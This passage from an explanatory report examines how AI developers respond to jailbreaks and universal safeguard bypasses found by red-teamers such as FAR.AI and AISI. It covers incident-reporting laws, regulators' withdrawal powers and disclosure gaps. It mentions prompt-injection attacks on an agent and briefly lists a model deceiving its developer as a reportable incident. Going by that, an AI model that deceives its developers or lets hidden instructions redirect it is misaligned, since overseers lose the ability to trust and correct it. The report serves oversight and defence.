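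FAR.AI concludes from the gap between the companies that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology", and says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work across disciplines. The results support a position between these two. Two companies resisted attacks that the other two didn't, so a defence exists. But FAR.AI also says the strongest safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement, so a company starting now couldn't copy them in a week.

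Before publishing, the researchers gave frontier companies an unredacted version of the report. They also gave SpaceXAI and Google the full transcripts of their models' answers, so both companies had what they needed to begin repairs. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out, which could show whether the same attacks still work.

### What the law requires

No law described here sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak. The main duties are to report serious incidents, and under most definitions a successful bypass alone does not count as an incident.

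#### Duties to report

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under Article 55, their developers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that causes harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A bypass that a researcher finds and nobody misuses would usually fall outside this definition.

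The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines for an initial report. These run from the time the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

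The code also requires a developer that signs it to keep checking whether its model's risks are acceptable. If they no longer are, the developer must act, and the measures listed include improving safeguards, restricting access and withdrawing the model. A universal bypass could make a risk unacceptable before anyone is hurt, although the developer is the first to judge whether it has. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign.

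California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of model weights or losses of control that hurt people, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The definition doesn't cover an ordinary jailbreak without such consequences.

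SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they respond to critical incidents, and to follow it. This requirement may matter more for bypasses than the law's other effect. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because a vague promise is hard to break, the law gives developers a reason to leave specific deadlines out of their frameworks.

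New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law but kept a shorter reporting period of 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Anthropic has also accepted duties to the US government outside these laws. As part of the agreement that ended the controls on Fable 5, it committed to report malicious activity and cooperate on future releases. The reporting commitment could cover misuse too minor for the California law, but it applies only to Anthropic.

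#### Powers to order a fix or withdrawal

Receiving a report doesn't give an agency the power to make a developer act on it. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 warning against conflating incident reporting with incident response partly concerns this difference. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can collect reports but can't order a developer to change a classifier or take a model offline. The amended New York law is similar. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

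The European Commission has had stronger powers available since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it. It may first hold a structured dialogue, where the developer can offer commitments and the Commission can make them binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These steps suit a lasting weakness better than a bypass that people are already using, since an evaluation and a dialogue could take longer than the repair.

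The US government's export-control order forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 within hours, but it covered who could receive the model, not how to repair it. The legal basis for using export controls this way is also in doubt. The EU has a procedure written for AI models, though it is likely to be slow.

CAISI and AISI, which have found many of the documented bypasses, work with companies through voluntary agreements. They can persuade a developer to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard, but those agreements don't let them require either.

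### Do developers change classifiers first and withdraw only under pressure?

In these cases, developers seem to start with the classifiers around a model and withdraw the model only when outsiders push them. The evidence that they start with classifiers is fairly good, if "classifiers" includes the other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's protocol mentions patching automated systems before it mentions retraining the model. Anthropic's reported changes in 2025 were all to its classifiers and the systems around them, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Outside experts give similar advice. Of the five measures that Timm and colleagues recommend, three add monitors or filters, and only one requires further training.

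This evidence partly reflects what the companies asked testers to attack, though. Anthropic had asked the institutes to attack its classifiers, so it changed the classifiers when the attacks succeeded. AISI's work for OpenAI also concentrated on the safeguards around the model. If the companies had asked for tests of refusal training alone, they would probably have reported more fine-tuning. ChatGPT Atlas is also a counterexample, since OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model in response to attacks its own system had found.

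There is very little evidence for the second half. Fable 5 is the only case in the table of a developer withdrawing a model, and the government required the withdrawal. The Grok image case is consistent with the pattern, because X announced its first limits on the day a regulator's deadline expired, but it involved a missing safeguard, not a bypassed one. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o within days without a government order, although many users were complaining. Public criticism is also outside pressure, and if it counts, almost any visible failure will fit the pattern.

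Severity could also explain both the pressure and the withdrawal. Governments and journalists pay most attention to the failures that look worst, and developers are most likely to consider withdrawing a model over those failures anyway. To separate the two explanations, outsiders would need to know about severe bypasses that never became public. The Fable 5 case is some evidence that pressure matters on its own, because Anthropic considered the bypass minor and withdrew the model only under the order.

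Developers do voluntarily restrict features they haven't yet released. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with memory switched off and tight limits on its network access, to reduce the danger from hidden instructions. This was easier for the company than a later restriction would have been, because no customer depended on those features yet. Testing before release may therefore lead to stronger measures than the same test a month later, which makes AISI's exclusion from early tests of Mythos 5.1 more significant.

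### Which cases never become public

Users notice when a model is withdrawn, but a developer can update a classifier without anyone outside the company knowing. The public cases therefore probably include nearly every withdrawal of a major model but only a small fraction of classifier changes, so withdrawal is likely even rarer than one case in nine.

Companies also have more reason to publicise a quick fix than a slow one. OpenAI said it fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within a business day, but gave no time for the bypasses that took repeated rounds of work with AISI. Both companies published these accounts to show the value of working with governments, so they were less likely to include a finding they had disputed or left unfixed.

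Davies said his team at AISI had worked with most of the frontier labs on universal jailbreaks for two years. The detailed accounts of what changed come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so these two look both more vulnerable and more responsive than companies that publish less. FAR.AI's results suggest that the two companies are not, at least, more vulnerable.

The non-disclosure terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties hide another group of cases. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. OpenAI declined to describe particular hidden-instruction attacks on ChatGPT Agent because doing so could guide future attackers. But the date of a report, the date of the repair and the general type of fix would be of little use to an attacker.

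Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also allow researchers to warn governments and other affected developers. They argue that secrecy can backfire because frustrated researchers may publish a working method to force a repair. They also note that Anthropic has recognised the risk that someone without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

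The reporting laws will fill only part of the gap. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. The summary will aggregate the incidents without naming the companies, and it won't include the many bypasses that are fixed before causing serious harm.
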